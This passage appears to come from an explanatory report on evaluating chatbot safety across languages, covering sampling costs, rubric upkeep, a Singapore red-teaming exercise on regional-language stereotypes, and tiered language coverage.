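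A random sample can stay the same size as the number of responses grows. The 200 verdicts in the earlier example would give a standard error of about three points whether the chatbot had written 10,000 responses or 10 million. At 200 verdicts per language for each version, a developer with 50 languages and 12 versions a year would need 120,000 verdicts a year. At six minutes each and £12 an hour, as in the earlier budget, these would take 12,000 hours and cost £144,000 in wages. A large company could easily pay this if it could find enough annotators.

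Rubrics also stay useful as long as someone keeps replacing the questions, because models improve and the answers may leak into their training data. The Frontier Model Forum recommends replacing questions regularly and keeping some private. Experts would still need to mark a sample of real responses from time to time to catch mistakes the rubrics don't cover.

Random samples are bad at finding rare failures. If one response in 1,000 contains a serious error, a sample of 200 has an 18% chance of including at least one. People who look for failures on purpose do much better. The Frontier Model Forum describes an exercise organised by Singapore in which more than 350 people across nine Asian countries tried to get models to produce stereotypes in regional languages, and succeeded more than 1,000 times. These examples give developers specific failures to fix and to include in later tests, but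 the total doesn't show how often ordinary users would see a stereotype.

No developer can do all of this in every language. The Frontier Model Forum suggests tiers, with full testing in a set of priority languages, basic testing in others, and a minimum standard of safety for low-resource languages. It would choose the priority languages partly by number of speakers and available resources. This is practical, but it could concentrate checking in the languages where judges already do best, a problem that Doğruöz and colleagues describe. Attackers can pick whichever language has the weakest protection, so the Forum recommends wider coverage for tests of deliberate attacks. For routine checks on judges, the governments' disagreement rates suggest a different order, with Japanese ahead of Telugu, and Telugu ahead of French, even though Japanese has plenty of text online.
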